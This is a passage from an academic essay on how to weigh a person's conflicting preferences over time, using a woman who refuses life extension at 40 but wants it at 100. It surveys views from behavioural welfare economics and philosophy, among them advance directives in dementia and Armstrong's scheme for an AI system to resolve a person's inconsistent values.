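In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden extends this attitude to a whole life. His "continuing person" treats everything she does as her own doing, including past choices she would not repeat and future choices she cannot predict or would not now approve of. She is made up of all her temporal selves, and none has authority over the others. She wants more options at every age, because whichever she takes will be her choice. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he compares her to someone choosing a pension at 30. At 80 she may want to take a world cruise, pay for care or leave her money to stray dogs, but she doesn't need to know which to see that a larger pension is better.

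A woman of 40 who thought like this would want the treatment to be available at 100 and to be free to stop it, so she would not sign an irrevocable refusal. Sugden and Parfit disagree here, because on Parfit's present-aim theory she may have every reason to sign one.

Many economists would object that some of her choices may be mistakes. They assume that people would choose consistently if they had better information, more attention or more self-control, and they treat those consistent choices as the measure of what is good for people. Sugden says this amounts to imagining an inner rational agent who deals with the world through an error-prone psychological shell. He complains that nobody has described how this agent would reason its way to consistent preferences. Psychologists can give the same kind of explanation for why cafeteria customers tend to take whichever snack is at eye level,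 whether it is fruit or cake, without supposing that one choice is correct and the other an error. If Sugden is right, there may be no fact about what the woman *really* wants underneath her wishes at 40 and at 100.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) that economists can identify some mistakes without assuming an inner rational agent. She agrees that people do not have a complete ranking of their options, but thinks they have more basic desires, such as for food that is healthy, tasty and cheap, and form preferences from these when they have to choose. Sometimes they do this badly. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over a mince pie because she thinks it contains meat has chosen badly by her own standards.

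Without clear evidence of such a mistake, Thoma would defer to people's choices, even inconsistent ones. She defends a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. After setting aside clear mistakes, they count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when she could have the first. If someone takes chocolate on some days and bananas on others, depending on where they are on the counter, neither is better for her. By the same test, neither death at 100 nor death at 101 is better for the woman, because she would choose differently at 40 and at 100. To favour either wish, someone would have to show that the other rests on a mistake.

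Sugden replied that basic desires may depend on context as much as choices do. He cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that whatever we are thinking about seems more important than it is. At 40, the woman is thinking about frailty when she fills in a form about old age, and at 100 she is thinking about death. Each may seem the most important thing in the world at the time. Thoma also raises a doubt about her own proposal. If we defer to people's ends even when they may be wrong about what is good for them, it isn't clear why we should stop deferring when they are wrong about the means.

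Sugden's account is least convincing about people who do not identify with what they choose. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015), Christian Schubert objects that the account assumes people who are unsure of their future preferences will reject any constraint on themselves. But many people with bipolar disorder favour constraining themselves through self-binding directives. Sugden concedes that someone may foresee a temptation she can't resist and want fewer options, like a resident of a small town who wishes she could stay away from the new hypermarket. He admits that he says little about such cases in his book, beyond expressing "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are.

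### The contented patient with dementia

Some people with dementia seem content even though they once asked doctors not to keep them alive in that condition. The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student and described in a medical journal in 1991. She read mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump around from day to day. She repeatedly painted much the same picture, and she loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

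In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

Dworkin argued that treating Margo would violate her autonomy. In his view, we let people make their own decisions, including bad ones, so that they can shape their lives according to their own characters and convictions. Margo can no longer do that, so her current wishes lack the authority that her earlier, autonomous decision still has.

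He also thought that treatment could be bad for her. He distinguished experiential interests, in enjoying things, from critical interests, in having the kind of life one believes to be good. Margo's painting and sandwiches serve her experiential interests. But if she believed that living her last years with dementia would make her life as a whole worse, her critical interests count against keeping her alive, even though she has forgotten them. Dworkin allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat a happy patient, but denied that doing so would respect her autonomy.

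Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should give priority to the patient in front of them. She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about the overall shape of their lives, since many take each day as it comes. People who sign directives may also know little about dementia and expect to be miserable when they will be content. A competent patient who learns she was wrong about an illness can change her instructions, but Margo can't. Dresser also raised the possibility that dementia could change someone so much that the signer has no more authority over the patient than a stranger would, though her conclusion does not depend on this. She thought law and policy should protect patients who still get real enjoyment from their lives, whatever they signed.

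Some evidence suggests that not everyone who gives such instructions wants doctors to follow them strictly. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to stay on dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's, and how much leeway a doctor and a relative should have to override that answer if doing so would be in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine per cent would allow no leeway, but 31 per cent would allow complete leeway. This gives Dresser some support, though it also suggests that overriding every directive would wrong the large minority who want theirs followed exactly.

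The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took an intermediate view in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She agreed with Dworkin that a mere desire lacks the authority of an autonomous choice, but she thought a patient's choices could have that authority even if he couldn't grasp his life as a whole, as long as he could still value things. A person who values something believes it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and typically thinks it bears on her own worth. One of Jaworska's examples is a patient known as Dr B, who dismissed the games at his day centre as filler but took pride in helping with a psychologist's research. Jaworska thought carers should follow such a patient's current values and help him act on them when he can't work out how. Her argument does not cover patients who can no longer value anything, so Dworkin's case for the directive may still hold for them.

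To apply Jaworska's view to Margo, we would need to know whether Margo merely enjoys painting or thinks that it matters. There is no such doubt about the woman of 100, who is lucid and can reconsider her critical interests as well as enjoy herself. Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska would all have reason to let her current decision prevail, since Dworkin defends the earlier wish only when the patient has lost the ability to revise it.

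### The argument from irreversibility

Doctors can usually stop a treatment that turns out to be a mistake, but they can't reverse a patient's death. This gives the woman a reason to renew her treatment even if she suspects her earlier self was right about old age.

Suppose she doesn't know what life after 100 will be like. Either every further year will be worth +4 to her or every one will be worth −6, with equal probability, and she will find out which after one year. If we leave aside the dread of death and count dying now as 0, ten more years are worth −10 on average, so if she had to commit to all ten or none, she should choose none. But if she can stop whenever she likes, she should try one. The first year is worth −1 on average. If it goes badly, she stops, and if it goes well, she has nine more years worth 36 in total. Trying a year is therefore worth −1 + ½ × 36 = 17 on average.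 Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument in 1974 for delaying irreversible development of natural areas.

The argument is good for the first year but weaker for each year after that. By 105 she will know what such years are like, and she will learn little by waiting. The argument also supports whichever preference keeps more choices open, which may be the long-term one. If someone in sudden despair wants to die tonight but has always wanted a long life, the irreversibility of death is a reason to wait.

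The case for following the short-term preference fails when the short-term choice also closes off options. Someone who tries heroin for a year to see whether she likes it may be unable to stop by the end, or may no longer want to. A man who spends his retirement savings at 60 cannot decide at 70 to keep them. A woman who pays for life-extending treatment with money she meant to leave to her grandchildren may no longer be able to leave it to them. And a person with early dementia who wants to die before it becomes severe may lose the ability to make that decision while she waits.

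The calculation also assumes that she will stop if the year goes badly. The naive woman in the lifespan model could stop on any birthday but never does. If she too would carry on for ten years regardless, being free to stop doesn't help her, and her prospects fall back to −10.

In Dworkin's view, treating Margo would also have an irreversible result, because if she dies years later with advanced dementia, nobody can give her the ending she wanted.

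### A total that nobody chose

Granting the woman's wish each year may, as in the lifespan model, give her a life she would have refused as a whole. At 109 she would rather live to 110 than die immediately, but only because she has already lived through the years she would have refused.

A present-aim theorist can answer that at 100 she has most reason to renew the treatment once and to arrange, if she can, for it to end at 101. But at 101 she will have just as much reason to cancel that arrangement. The theory explains why she should, at each age, resist what she wants at other ages, but it doesn't settle which of these wishes a doctor should help her carry out.

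Sugden can reply that nobody deprived her of anything. She could have stopped on any birthday, and a continuing person will regard the whole ten years as her own doing. This reply is convincing if she looks back at 110 without regret, but much less so if she tells her doctor every year that she wishes she had stopped, and then renews again. She then lacks the attitude to her own choices that Sugden's argument requires.

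The objection also depends on the extra years being bad for her, since the fact that nobody planned them is not in itself a cause for concern. People often end up with more of something than they would have agreed to in advance. A man who would never have agreed to forty years in one job may stay a year at a time and be glad he did.

### When the desire to live outlasts the reasons for living

The philosopher Douglas MacLean (2024) raises a different doubt, about how much we can infer from the wish to go on living. In *Longevity*, he describes his mother at 85, when she had Alzheimer's disease and could barely hold a meaningful conversation. She was mostly cheerful and liked company and walks. When he mentioned plans more than six months ahead, she dismissed them as irrelevant, yet she exercised regularly, ate carefully and took her medicines every day.

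MacLean concludes that she had a desire to live but no interest in being alive in the medium-term future. By an interest he means a desire the person has reason to satisfy. The raw desire to live has evolutionary roots, and people and animals can feel it even when they have little or nothing left to live for. His example is a mortally injured bird that struggles towards safety until it dies. If the woman at 100 would want another year no matter what it contained, her wanting it is poor evidence that the year would be good for her.

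This is a serious problem for anyone who follows the short-term preference because it seems a reliable guide to the person's good. It is less of a problem for the simplest version of the present-aim theory, on which even a raw desire gives her a reason to act. Someone who holds the critical version might call the desire irrational, but Parfit points out that irrational desires can matter indirectly. A claustrophobic person may know that she is in no danger and still have a reason to leave a small room, because she intensely dislikes being in it. Similarly, a woman who is terrified of dying has a reason to avoid the terror, if she can do more than postpone it.

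MacLean's example also partly supports following the short-term preference. His mother enjoyed her visitors and her walks, so she had reasons to want to live for the next few months, even if she had none to want to live for the next few years. If someone had asked her every six months whether she wanted to go on, her answer might have been reasonable each time.

Healthy people with much to look forward to have an interest in living longer, but MacLean thinks satisfying it rarely adds to the value of a life that is already full. In his view, if Aunt Tillie and Uncle Joe both lived full and happy lives, Tillie's life was not better because it lasted six years longer. He uses this to argue against public spending on longer lifespans, though he does not want to prevent anyone from living as long as she reasonably desires. His claim also weakens the case for the woman's earlier wish. He thinks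 ordinary ailments do not make a life worse as a whole, though severe and prolonged pain or disability can. Unless she had something that bad to fear, a year past 100 would not have spoiled the life she was trying to protect at 40.

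## Giving weight to every period's preference

Following only the woman's wish at 40, or only her wish at 100, lets one temporal self decide for all the others. We could instead consult all of them. This is easiest when they agree. Economists call the rule for such cases the multiself Pareto criterion, which says that one option is better than another if every temporal self prefers it. The rule can help even a person in conflict with herself, because selves who disagree about which option is best can still agree that one option is worse than another.

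### When every temporal self agrees

Caliendo and Findley illustrate this with a fruit tree. Its owner plants it in period 0, when she has nothing else to decide. The tree bears one fruit per period from period 1 until one period before it dies. She can eat each fruit as soon as it appears or leave it for one period to ripen, but it rots if she leaves it any longer. Suppose an unripe fruit is worth 1 to her and a ripe one 2, with β = 0.4 and δ = 1. In period 0 she would like to let every fruit ripen. But once a fruit appears, eating it is worth 1 and waiting is worth only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so she eats it. She foresees that she will do this every time, but unless she can commit in advance, she never eats a ripe fruit.

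If the tree bears two fruits, she decides in three periods. Without commitment, she eats an unripe fruit in period 1, another in period 2, and nothing in period 3. With commitment, she eats nothing in period 1 and a ripe fruit in each of the next two periods. The table shows what the two plans are worth to each self, assuming she does not care about fruit she has already eaten.

| Temporal self | With commitment | Without commitment |
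|---|---|---|
| Period 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Period 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Period 2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Period 3 | 2 | 0 |

Every self is better off with commitment, even the one in period 1, who gives up a fruit she could eat at once. She values commitment at 0.4 × (2 + 2) = 1.6 and the alternative at 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. If the tree bore only one fruit, there would be two decision points, and she would object because commitment would give her 0.8 instead of 1.

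Adding another self makes agreement easier, even though it adds another point of view. The self in period 1 most wants to eat the first fruit now and have her later selves wait for all the others. A commitment to wait every time departs from this plan in only two periods, however long the tree lives. Without commitment, her later selves depart from it in every period after the first. Each extra fruit therefore adds 0.8 to the value she puts on commitment and only 0.4 to the value she puts on doing without it.

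The number of decision points needed for all the selves to agree depends on β and on how much better ripe fruit is than unripe fruit. There must be at least 11 if β is 0.1, and at least 6 if β is 0.4 but ripe fruit is only a third better. Caliendo and Findley also consider a person who has a cake to eat over several periods. In that case, the number required ranges from 4 to 9 for values of β between 0.2 and 0.8.

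The result requires the selves to care about periods other than their own, since the owner in period 1 accepts the commitment only for the sake of the fruit she will eat later. If each self cared only about her own period, any departure from what they do without commitment would hurt at least one of them. The selves must also foresee one another's choices. A naive owner would expect to eat ripe fruit from next period onwards, and it isn't clear whether we should judge her welfare by what she expects or by what she will get. Caliendo and Findley set that problem aside. The result holds however much the selves care about the past, as long as they give past fruit less weight than present fruit.

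Unanimity also doesn't show that the commitment is the best plan. If the tree bore three fruits, the owner could eat the first one unripe and let the other two ripen. All her selves would prefer this to no commitment. But the self in period 1 would prefer it to full commitment, while the self in period 2 would prefer full commitment, so we can't use unanimity to choose between the two.

The lifespan model gives a similar result. On every birthday from her fortieth to her hundredth, the woman prefers death at 100 to death at 110. By the multiself Pareto criterion, granting ten yearly wishes is therefore worse than granting none, at least if we consult only the selves who exist in either case. The fruit tree's owner has the same selves under either plan, but the woman has no self aged 105 if she dies at 100. If being dead counts as 0, the selves aged 101 to 109 would also prefer death at 100,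 because the model makes each of their years bad. If those years were good, these selves would lose the most from death at 100. The criterion does not rank death at 100 against death at 101, because the woman prefers the first at 40 and the second at 100.

### Ranking options only where choices never conflict

The method that Thoma defends ranks one option above another only if a person never chooses the second when she could have the first. It extends the idea of agreement to choices of every kind. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use it to compare what she chooses at different times, or when the options are worded differently or listed in a different order. Their ranking never leads from A to B to C and back to A with each step counted as an improvement. They also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs than theirs must sometimes overrule a person, by ranking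 another available option above one she freely chose.

Bernheim and Rangel apply the method to someone who chooses y over x a day ahead but x over y when the day comes. One might trust the earlier choice because temptation could not yet affect it, or the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel hold that we cannot tell from her choices alone which view is right, so they leave x and y unranked.

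In some cases this amounts to the multiself Pareto criterion. In the noise experiment that Sugden discusses, people asked for more money after thinking about a high number, and we can treat each number as bringing out a different self. If a person would prefer one option to another whatever number she had just thought about, the preferred option is better by both standards.

With present bias, however, Bernheim and Rangel's test is stricter. The owner of the fruit tree eats her fruit unripe although she could wait. Bernheim and Rangel treat her series of decisions as a single choice by a single person, so by their account she has chosen unripe fruit over ripe. If she could commit herself in period 0, she would choose ripe fruit. Because she chooses differently in the two situations, neither outcome is better by their test, even though all her selves prefer the ripe fruit.

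They also work out in general when a person with present bias will have a clear ranking. One series of benefits is better than another only if it is worth more when we value it by

u(1) + βδ·u(2) + (βδ)²·u(3) + …

while valuing the other series in the ordinary way, with β applied only once to each later period. (Benefits here are never negative.) The powers of β allow for the fact that someone who decides one period at a time can apply her present bias afresh at each step. With three decision points, ripe fruit comes to 0 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.16 × 2 = 1.12, which is less than the 1.4 that unripe fruit is worth in the ordinary way.

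Over long periods the test becomes almost impossible to pass. If β is 0.95 and each period is a day, a benefit a year away has a weight of less than a hundred-millionth. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion may help only with short-term problems, such as putting off a task for a few days, and not with saving for retirement. A person deciding at 40 how to die at 100 is planning much further ahead.

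One defence of leaving such cases unranked is that the available evidence can't settle them. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) argues that if someone consistently chooses A over B, and we cannot get her to choose B without misleading, confusing or coercing her, we can safely conclude that she is better off with A. The woman gives different answers at the two ages without being misled or coerced, so her choices support no such conclusion. Unless someone can show that one of the answers rests on a mistake, the method gives no guidance to her doctor, who has to either treat her or let her die.

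### Adding up what the selves want

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should judge each option by a weighted average of the values that her past, present and future selves place on it. This lets her compare options even when those selves disagree. Suppose that a man of 30 values a career in exploration at 8 and one in accountancy at 2, and expects to value them at 3 and 9 when he is 50. If he gives the two selves equal weight, the careers tie at 5.5. If he gives his present self a weight of 0.6 and his later self 0.4, exploration scores 6 and accountancy 4.8. The choice can therefore depend on the weights, and people who agree that every self should count may still disagree about how much.

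The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, object to giving one self all the weight. Economists usually judge a plan by the preferences a person has when she makes it. Caplin and Leahy call this a "dictatorship of the present". They argue that, like other dictatorships, it settles questions quickly but may do great and predictable harm to those without a voice, in this case the person's future selves. Their objection applies equally to a doctor who grants the woman's wish at 100 because it is what she wants now, and to a woman of 40 who binds herself irrevocably, since she too imposes her present view on someone who will have a different one.

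Caplin and Leahy also argue that a person's earlier and later selves disagree even when she has no present bias. An exponential discounter keeps to her plans but may still regret her earlier choices. At 60 she may wish she had saved more at 30, because she would now have the money and the sacrifice would be long past. For all her selves to rank whole lives the same way, she would have to care more about the past than the present. At 30, she would have to care more about an apple she ate at three than about one she could eat today. Caplin and Leahy find it more plausible that people discount the past as well as the future. For example, most people would rather have finished an unpleasant job last week than have to do it this evening.

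If so, giving every self an equal say does not give every period equal weight. Suppose that a person lives for three periods, discounts future benefits by a factor of 0.9 per period and does not care about past ones. Only her first self cares about a benefit in the first period, so it has a total weight of 1. All three selves care about a benefit in the third period, so it has a total weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If she instead discounts past benefits at the same rate as future ones, the middle period has the most weight, because it is at most one period away from each of her selves.

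We can choose the weights on a person's successive selves so that every period counts the same. If each self discounts the future by 5 per cent a year and ignores the past, the current self should have a weight of 1 and the self in each later year a weight of one-twentieth. These small weights on later selves are enough to produce the equal concern for all parts of life that Sidgwick demanded.

A critic might ask why one benefit should count three times just because three selves care about it. Caplin and Leahy distinguish two views of what the selves' valuations measure. One, which goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, is that we enjoy a good meal beforehand by looking forward to it and afterwards by remembering it. If the valuations measure these pleasures, adding them up just counts every pleasure. The other view, which Caplin and Leahy associate with Paul Samuelson, is that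 we enjoy the meal only while we are eating it. Our valuations of it at other times are then more like opinions about how to run our lives, and adding them up means counting opinions. Someone who cares only about enjoyment could ignore the opinions and add up how good each period is in itself, which is the long-run criterion with no discounting.

### Putting the selves on one scale

To add up valuations, we also need to know that a 5 from one self means the same as a 5 from another. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, propose that each self give 1 to her favourite option, 0 to her least favourite, and scores in between to the others, according to how strongly she prefers them. Each self therefore has the same range of scores to give, however strong or weak her feelings are. The option with the highest total is chosen.

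Peitler and Schlag developed the rule for groups of people, in response to a theorem by Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of conditions that seem reasonable. One condition is that a group's choice should depend only on how its members rank the available options. They test this condition with a case of five children. Four would get 1,001 toys each under one plan and 1,000 under another, so they prefer the first plan. The fifth has a fatal illness that only the second plan would cure. If we know only how the children rank the two plans, the first wins by four to one. To see how little the extra toy matters, we have to compare both plans with a third outcome, such as one in which one of those four children dies.

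Peitler and Schlag have two versions of their rule. One sets each person's scale by the options available, and the other by all the options that could arise in that kind of situation. They use the first to judge how a person should spread her consumption over her life. They recommend it over long-run utility, which they say violates a basic condition, a strong form of the Pareto principle. Under this condition, B must be better than A if at least one self prefers B to A and none prefers A to B.

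Long-run utility can violate the strong Pareto condition. Suppose a person without present bias, whose δ is 0.9, can have a benefit of 9 in period 1 or a benefit of 10 in period 2, and that her selves care nothing for the past. In period 1 she is indifferent, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. In period 2 she would much rather have the 10, since the 9 would already be over. From period 3 onwards she is indifferent again. One self prefers the 10 and none prefers the 9, so the 10 is better by the strong Pareto condition. But the two options tie by the long-run criterion, because long-run utility for someone with no present bias is just the utility of her first self, who is indifferent.

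This failure is narrow, because the criterion can tie two options when one is better but never ranks the worse one first. If the selves ignore the past, the failure also occurs only when β is exactly 1. With β = 0.6, the self in period 1 would value the 10 at only 5.4 and would object to waiting, so the selves would no longer agree. Working backwards from the last period shows that whenever β is below 1, any change that benefits at least one of these selves and harms none also raises long-run utility. So the failure does not arise for people with present bias, for whom O'Donoghue and Rabin proposed the criterion.

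Sidgwick would probably say that the self in period 2 is mistaken, since she prefers the later benefit only because the earlier one is over. Peitler and Schlag count her preference like any other. They assume indifference to the past as a benchmark and leave it to others to find out whether people are indifferent to it.

The assumption greatly affects what their rule recommends. Suppose someone has a cake to eat over three days, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and her enjoyment each day is the square root of the amount she eats. Under the long-run criterion, she should eat a third each day. Under Peitler and Schlag's rule, she should eat about 11 per cent on the first day, 29 per cent on the second and nearly 60 per cent on the third, because all three selves care about the last day's slice and only the first self cares about the first day's. Few people would think that she wrongs her later selves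 by eating equal amounts each day.

### Whether the yearly wishes outvote the lifelong one

Only one of the woman's yearly wishes, the wish to reach 101, conflicts with her lifelong wish to die at 100, so the number of yearly wishes does not make a sum favour keeping her alive. If she has held the lifelong wish since she was 40, sixty yearly selves prefer death at 100 to death at 101, and only her self at 100 disagrees. With two options, Peitler and Schlag's rule gives each self one full point to award, so death at 100 wins by sixty to one.

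A majority like this is hardly a reason to let someone die. It depends on giving votes to people she no longer is, and Parfit's example of the man who stopped caring about Venice suggests that we don't have to satisfy old desires in proportion to how long we had them. If past selves have no vote, the woman of 100 wins. If each has one-sixtieth of the present self's weight, the vote is tied. Caplin and Leahy point out that a planner may be tempted to stop counting past selves as time goes on, since nobody can change how they felt. A planner who did this would be no more consistent than the woman, approving her refusal of treatment at 40 and overturning it at 100.

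Future selves raise a different problem, because the decision determines how many of them there will be. If she gets another year, she will want one more at 101, and then again at 102. Suppose we count each satisfied wish as a reason for treatment. If the treatment worked for long enough, she would make the sixty-first of these wishes at 160, and the selves who made them would outnumber the sixty earlier selves. But we would be creating these later selves by granting wishes, and then counting their wishes as a reason for having granted them. Each of them also wants only one more year, so we can't treat their wishes together as a wish for sixty-one years.

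The result also depends on how we divide up her life. If we count years, her earlier adulthood has sixty votes. If we count stages of life, it might have one vote and her old age another. Nobody thinks that a person literally consists of yearly selves, so we cannot discover the right number of votes by examining her life more closely.

Even if each stage gets one vote, we still have to compare how much the two selves care. In the lifespan model, the woman of 40 values death at 100 at −1.5 and death at 101 at −2.4, while the woman of 100 values them at −5 and −4.5. On Peitler and Schlag's scale, each gives 1 to the option she prefers and 0 to the other, so the two options tie. Suppose a third option, living to 110, becomes available, and both selves like it least and give it 0. The woman of 40 now gives 1 to death at 100 and 0.9 to death at 101, while the woman of 100 gives them 0.94 and 1.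 Adding an option that neither self wants has broken the tie, and death at 100 wins by 1.94 to 1.90.

Peitler and Schlag would reply that the third option tells us how strongly each self feels, just as the thought of a child dying does in the example with the toys. But it is strange that a woman's doctor should let her die because a longer treatment has come on the market. Their second version avoids this by setting the scale by every option that could arise. Somebody then has to decide which options could arise, including whether a healthy life to 150 or a painful death at 45 should count.

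No fact about the woman seems to determine how to weigh her selves' preferences against each other. In the model we could add up the numbers because we invented them and put them all in the same unit. A real person's preferences at different times have no common unit. A planner could choose the weights for her, or let her own meta-preferences set them, as Armstrong proposes.

### Treating each choice as a precedent

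A person might also come to terms with her later selves on her own. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, describes how she could do so by bargaining with them. He starts from a different discounting formula, which he thinks fits the behaviour of people and animals better than the one with β:

value now = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

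Here k measures impatience. With this formula, value falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, so distant rewards keep some of their influence.

Suppose that k is 0.9 and that every ten days a person can have either 1.5 at once or 10 after a ten-day wait. Today the 10 is worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9) = 1, so she takes the 1.5. But if she had to make the next four choices together, the four smaller rewards would be worth 1.78 in total and the four larger ones 2.15, so she would wait every time. An exponential discounter who also valued the first 10 at 1 would value the four smaller rewards at 1.67 and the four larger ones at 1.11, so she would still take the smaller ones. Choosing in bundles can also help someone with present bias if δ is close to 1. The owner of the fruit tree won't wait for one fruit, but if she has to decide about two together, she will wait for both.

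People usually face temptations one at a time. Someone facing a temptation would most like to give in today and resist from tomorrow onwards, so she needs some reason to think that giving in today will make her lose the later rewards. Ainslie suggests that she treats today's choice as a precedent. If a recovering alcoholic has a drink tonight, she will find it harder to believe that she will stay sober next week, and without that belief she has little reason to resist then. He compares this to countries that avoid using even one nuclear weapon in case nuclear war becomes normal. The difference is that her later selves do not punish her for breaking the agreement, but stop keeping it themselves because they no longer expect it to hold.

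Ainslie supports this with a thought experiment about a smoker who is trying to quit. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette she is craving would then achieve nothing. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, she still has no reason to refuse, since one cigarette would do little harm. Refusing seems worthwhile only if her future smoking is still in doubt. Ainslie concludes that the cigarette matters to her mainly as a test of what she will do later.

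Experiments also provide some evidence that bundling choices together can increase patience. The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students five choices, several days apart, between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. Many more students chose the larger sums when they had to make all five choices at the start than when they made them one at a time. A third group also chose one at a time, but the experimenters suggested that their current choice was the best guide to their future ones. This group's results fell in between. The pattern was the same with slices of pizza. Rats choosing between amounts of sugar water also waited more often when one choice settled the next three trials, so bundling can work without sophisticated reasoning.

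The evidence is better for bundling than for precedents. Students who hear that today's choice predicts their later ones may guess what result the experimenters want. Ainslie concedes that direct evidence is hard to get because the process depends on how people interpret their own choices. He thinks the best argument for his theory may be that it is simpler than its rivals.

An agreement of this kind also depends on whether the person can recognise a breach. Someone who has given up alcohol may decide that New Year's Eve doesn't count, then that her birthday doesn't, and then that Saturdays don't. But the line between drinking and not drinking is clear, whereas someone on a diet has to eat something, so almost any meal can pass as a reasonable exception. Ainslie thinks this is why about half of alcoholics eventually quit, while only about 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off,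 though the body's resistance to weight loss could also explain much of the difference.

The woman of 100 could reason in the same way. She renews as long as she expects each renewal to be her last. If she sees this renewal as a precedent for nine more, she must compare death now, at −5, with death at 110, at −12.6, and she will let the treatment lapse. Nobody has to overrule her, and she does not have to forget what she wants now. Her hundredth birthday also gives her a clear line for stopping, unlike her 103rd.

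But a clear line may be in the wrong place. She could keep just as firmly to a rule of renewing for as long as she can recognise her family, and that would be a better rule if those years were good. Bargaining could help her keep either rule, so she would still need some other way to choose between them. She also has less to bargain with than a smoker. A smoker who refuses a cigarette can look forward to years of better health as a reward, whereas the woman would only avoid years she expects to be bad. She has to be sure enough that they would be bad to act on it while she still wants one of them.

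## Letting the person's preferences about preferences decide

If no fact about the 100-year-old woman determines how much each of her wishes should count, she might decide that herself. Armstrong raises this possibility in *Humans are not agents*, asking what the person would want if she could choose between her preferences. She may think that fear of dying is a bad reason to go on living, and wish she didn't feel it. Or she may be glad that she still wants to be alive. Either attitude is a meta-preference, and would give her doctor guidance that the two wishes alone do not.

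### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made preferences about preferences central to his account of what a person is. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, but not want the craving to make him take it. When someone wants a particular desire to move him to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

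Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling addict, who hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to win. He struggles and takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt thinks this man has identified himself with the desire to abstain, so he can meaningfully say that the force that made him take the drug was not his own. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which prevails. Frankfurt was writing about free will and was not proposing a measure of welfare, but his example suggests one, in which helping the unwilling addict means helping him act on the desire he wants to win.

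Richard Jeffrey fitted such attitudes into decision theory in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). In his version, people rank ways the world might be, including ways in which a person has a certain preference. A smoker can therefore prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer to be someone who would rather abstain, without contradicting himself, because the two preferences compare different things.

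The economist Amartya Sen developed a broader idea in *Rational Fools* (1977), the meta-ranking, which ranks whole preference rankings, including ones the person does not have. Someone who enjoys meat but wishes she liked vegetarian food more places a vegetarian's ranking above her own. Sen allowed a meta-ranking to leave some rankings uncompared, which may matter for the woman of 100. She might wish she wanted to go on living only while she could recognise her family, which is neither what she wanted at 40 nor what she wants now. She could be sure of this and still have no view on whether her wish at 40 or her present wish is the better one to have.

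Consulting meta-preferences is attractive because it lets the person settle the conflict herself. An economist who sets β to 1 decides for her that nearness in time should not count, whereas a doctor who asks which wish she would rather act on does not have to take a position on whether it should. The approach can also support a self-binding directive for a patient with bipolar disorder who disowns the wishes she has when ill, without pressing one on a patient who does not disown them.

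### Armstrong's weights and endorsements

Frankfurt gives no way to calculate how strong a second-order desire must be to settle a conflict. Armstrong tries to provide one in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). He wants an AI system to turn one person's contradictory preferences into a single consistent ranking that it can act on. For each value the person might hold, the system estimates how strongly she holds it, as a weight roughly between 0 and 1. It also estimates the value's endorsements, meaning how much someone who holds it approves or disapproves of particular outcomes or of other values.

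Armstrong's example is someone who likes bacon and wants to be slim. He sometimes eats bacon, which is evidence that he values it. He also feels ashamed afterwards, or takes steps in advance to avoid it, which is evidence that he values being slim. The system multiplies each value's weight by its endorsements, adds up the results and pursues whatever scores best overall, which might be eating bacon on Sundays.

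Disapproving of a desire is different from wanting the opposite. Armstrong contrasts "I want to be thin" and "I want to be fat" with "I don't want to care about my weight". If a man wants to be thin but doesn't want to care about his weight, the system can give his desire to be thin less influence, or none, but it can't treat him as wanting to be fat. Similarly, if the woman of 100 doesn't want fear to govern her, the system can disregard a wish for another year that comes from fear, but it can't conclude that she wishes to die unless her other preferences support that.

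In a fuller 2019 version of the scheme, Armstrong defines a preference as a comparison a person makes in her head when she imagines a situation, such as being rich instead of poor. The preference's weight is the intensity of that comparison. Since nobody has thought about every situation, the system would also work out how she would answer short hypothetical questions. Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations, however certain the person feels. A woman of 40 knows little about being 100, so her wish to die by then might count for less than its intensity suggests.

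The system then combines the highest meta-preferences, uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences one level below, and works down to the person's ordinary preferences. Higher-level preferences do not automatically override lower ones. As Armstrong says, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person, or empathy for an enemy.

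### How strong a meta-preference has to be

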